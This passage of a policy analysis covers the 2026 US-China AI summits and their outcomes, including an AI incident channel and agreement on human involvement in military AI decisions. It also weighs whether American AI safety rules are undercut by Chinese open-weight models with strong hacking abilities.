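Only the Chinese government can require a Chinese lab to test a model or withhold its weights, so an agreement with China could in principle do more than any of these measures. The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

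| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start new talks on AI safety |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI |

At the Washington summit, the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called it the AI Dialogue. In both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the forum's task is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

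Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety measures but gave few specifics. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

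Nothing announced so far covers the publication of weights, but the incident channel could still be useful. If criminals used a DeepSeek model to attack an American power company, the US government might suspect the Chinese government, and a quick exchange of evidence could prevent a dangerous mistake.

As a realistic next step, each country could tell the other before a lab publishes a model with strong hacking skills, and share test results. China would have reasons to agree, because foreign attackers can use GLM-5.3 against Chinese networks too. The two countries are much less likely to promise to withhold such models altogether, because each government would have to trust the other's labs and China would give up an important way of winning foreign users.

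Wider tensions between the United States and China also hinder cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

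### Whether cheap foreign models make safety rules futile

Critics of American safety rules argue that they would burden American labs while doing nothing about Chinese ones. If a rule keeps a powerful American model off the market, attackers can wait for a Chinese model with the same capabilities, and honest customers can buy from China in the meantime. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee give this argument some support in the report's foreword, where they write that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Remler complains that research and regulation have concentrated on American developers while giving Chinese ones "a free pass".

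Chinese models' lag behind American ones limits what some rules can achieve. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model matches a new American model's hacking skill after five months. Delaying the American model's public release by three months can give defenders three extra months of protection. Delaying it by a year can give them at most five, because after that attackers have the Chinese model. For the other seven months, the rule would mainly hurt American customers.

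But a five-month lead is useful. It gave Anthropic's partners time to find and fix flaws with Mythos Preview before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. They had that time only because the ability appeared first in a closed model, whose developer could decide who got access. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, and a rule would require a less careful company to do the same. In Z.ai's own tests, the newest American models are again well ahead of GLM-5.3, so there is another such period to use now.

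Many safety rules are also useful whatever China does. Testing a model before release shows the government which abilities will soon be available to everyone. Protecting a lab's weights from theft keeps the lead from suddenly disappearing. Reporting serious incidents lets other labs avoid the same mistakes. These rules cost a large company little compared with training a model, and they seem unlikely to drive many customers to Chinese competitors.

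Limits on the pace of progress, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, are the hardest case. A one-month testing period shortens America's lead once, by about a month, while a slower rate of progress keeps shortening it every month. If American labs started six months ahead and then advanced 25% more slowly, while Chinese labs kept their present pace, the lead would be gone in two years.

However, Chinese labs might not keep that pace. They learn from American methods and train on the outputs of American models, so slower progress in the United States would probably slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. If they depend heavily on American work, a US slowdown would preserve most of the American lead. Otherwise, Beijing would have to commit to a matching slowdown.

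The case for regulating American labs first would be weaker if a Chinese lab took the lead and published its weights immediately. Defenders would then have no advance warning, and governments would need their patching programmes and test teams ready before the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one general index, which shows that this scenario is plausible, though Moonshot had deliberately left hacking out of the model's training.
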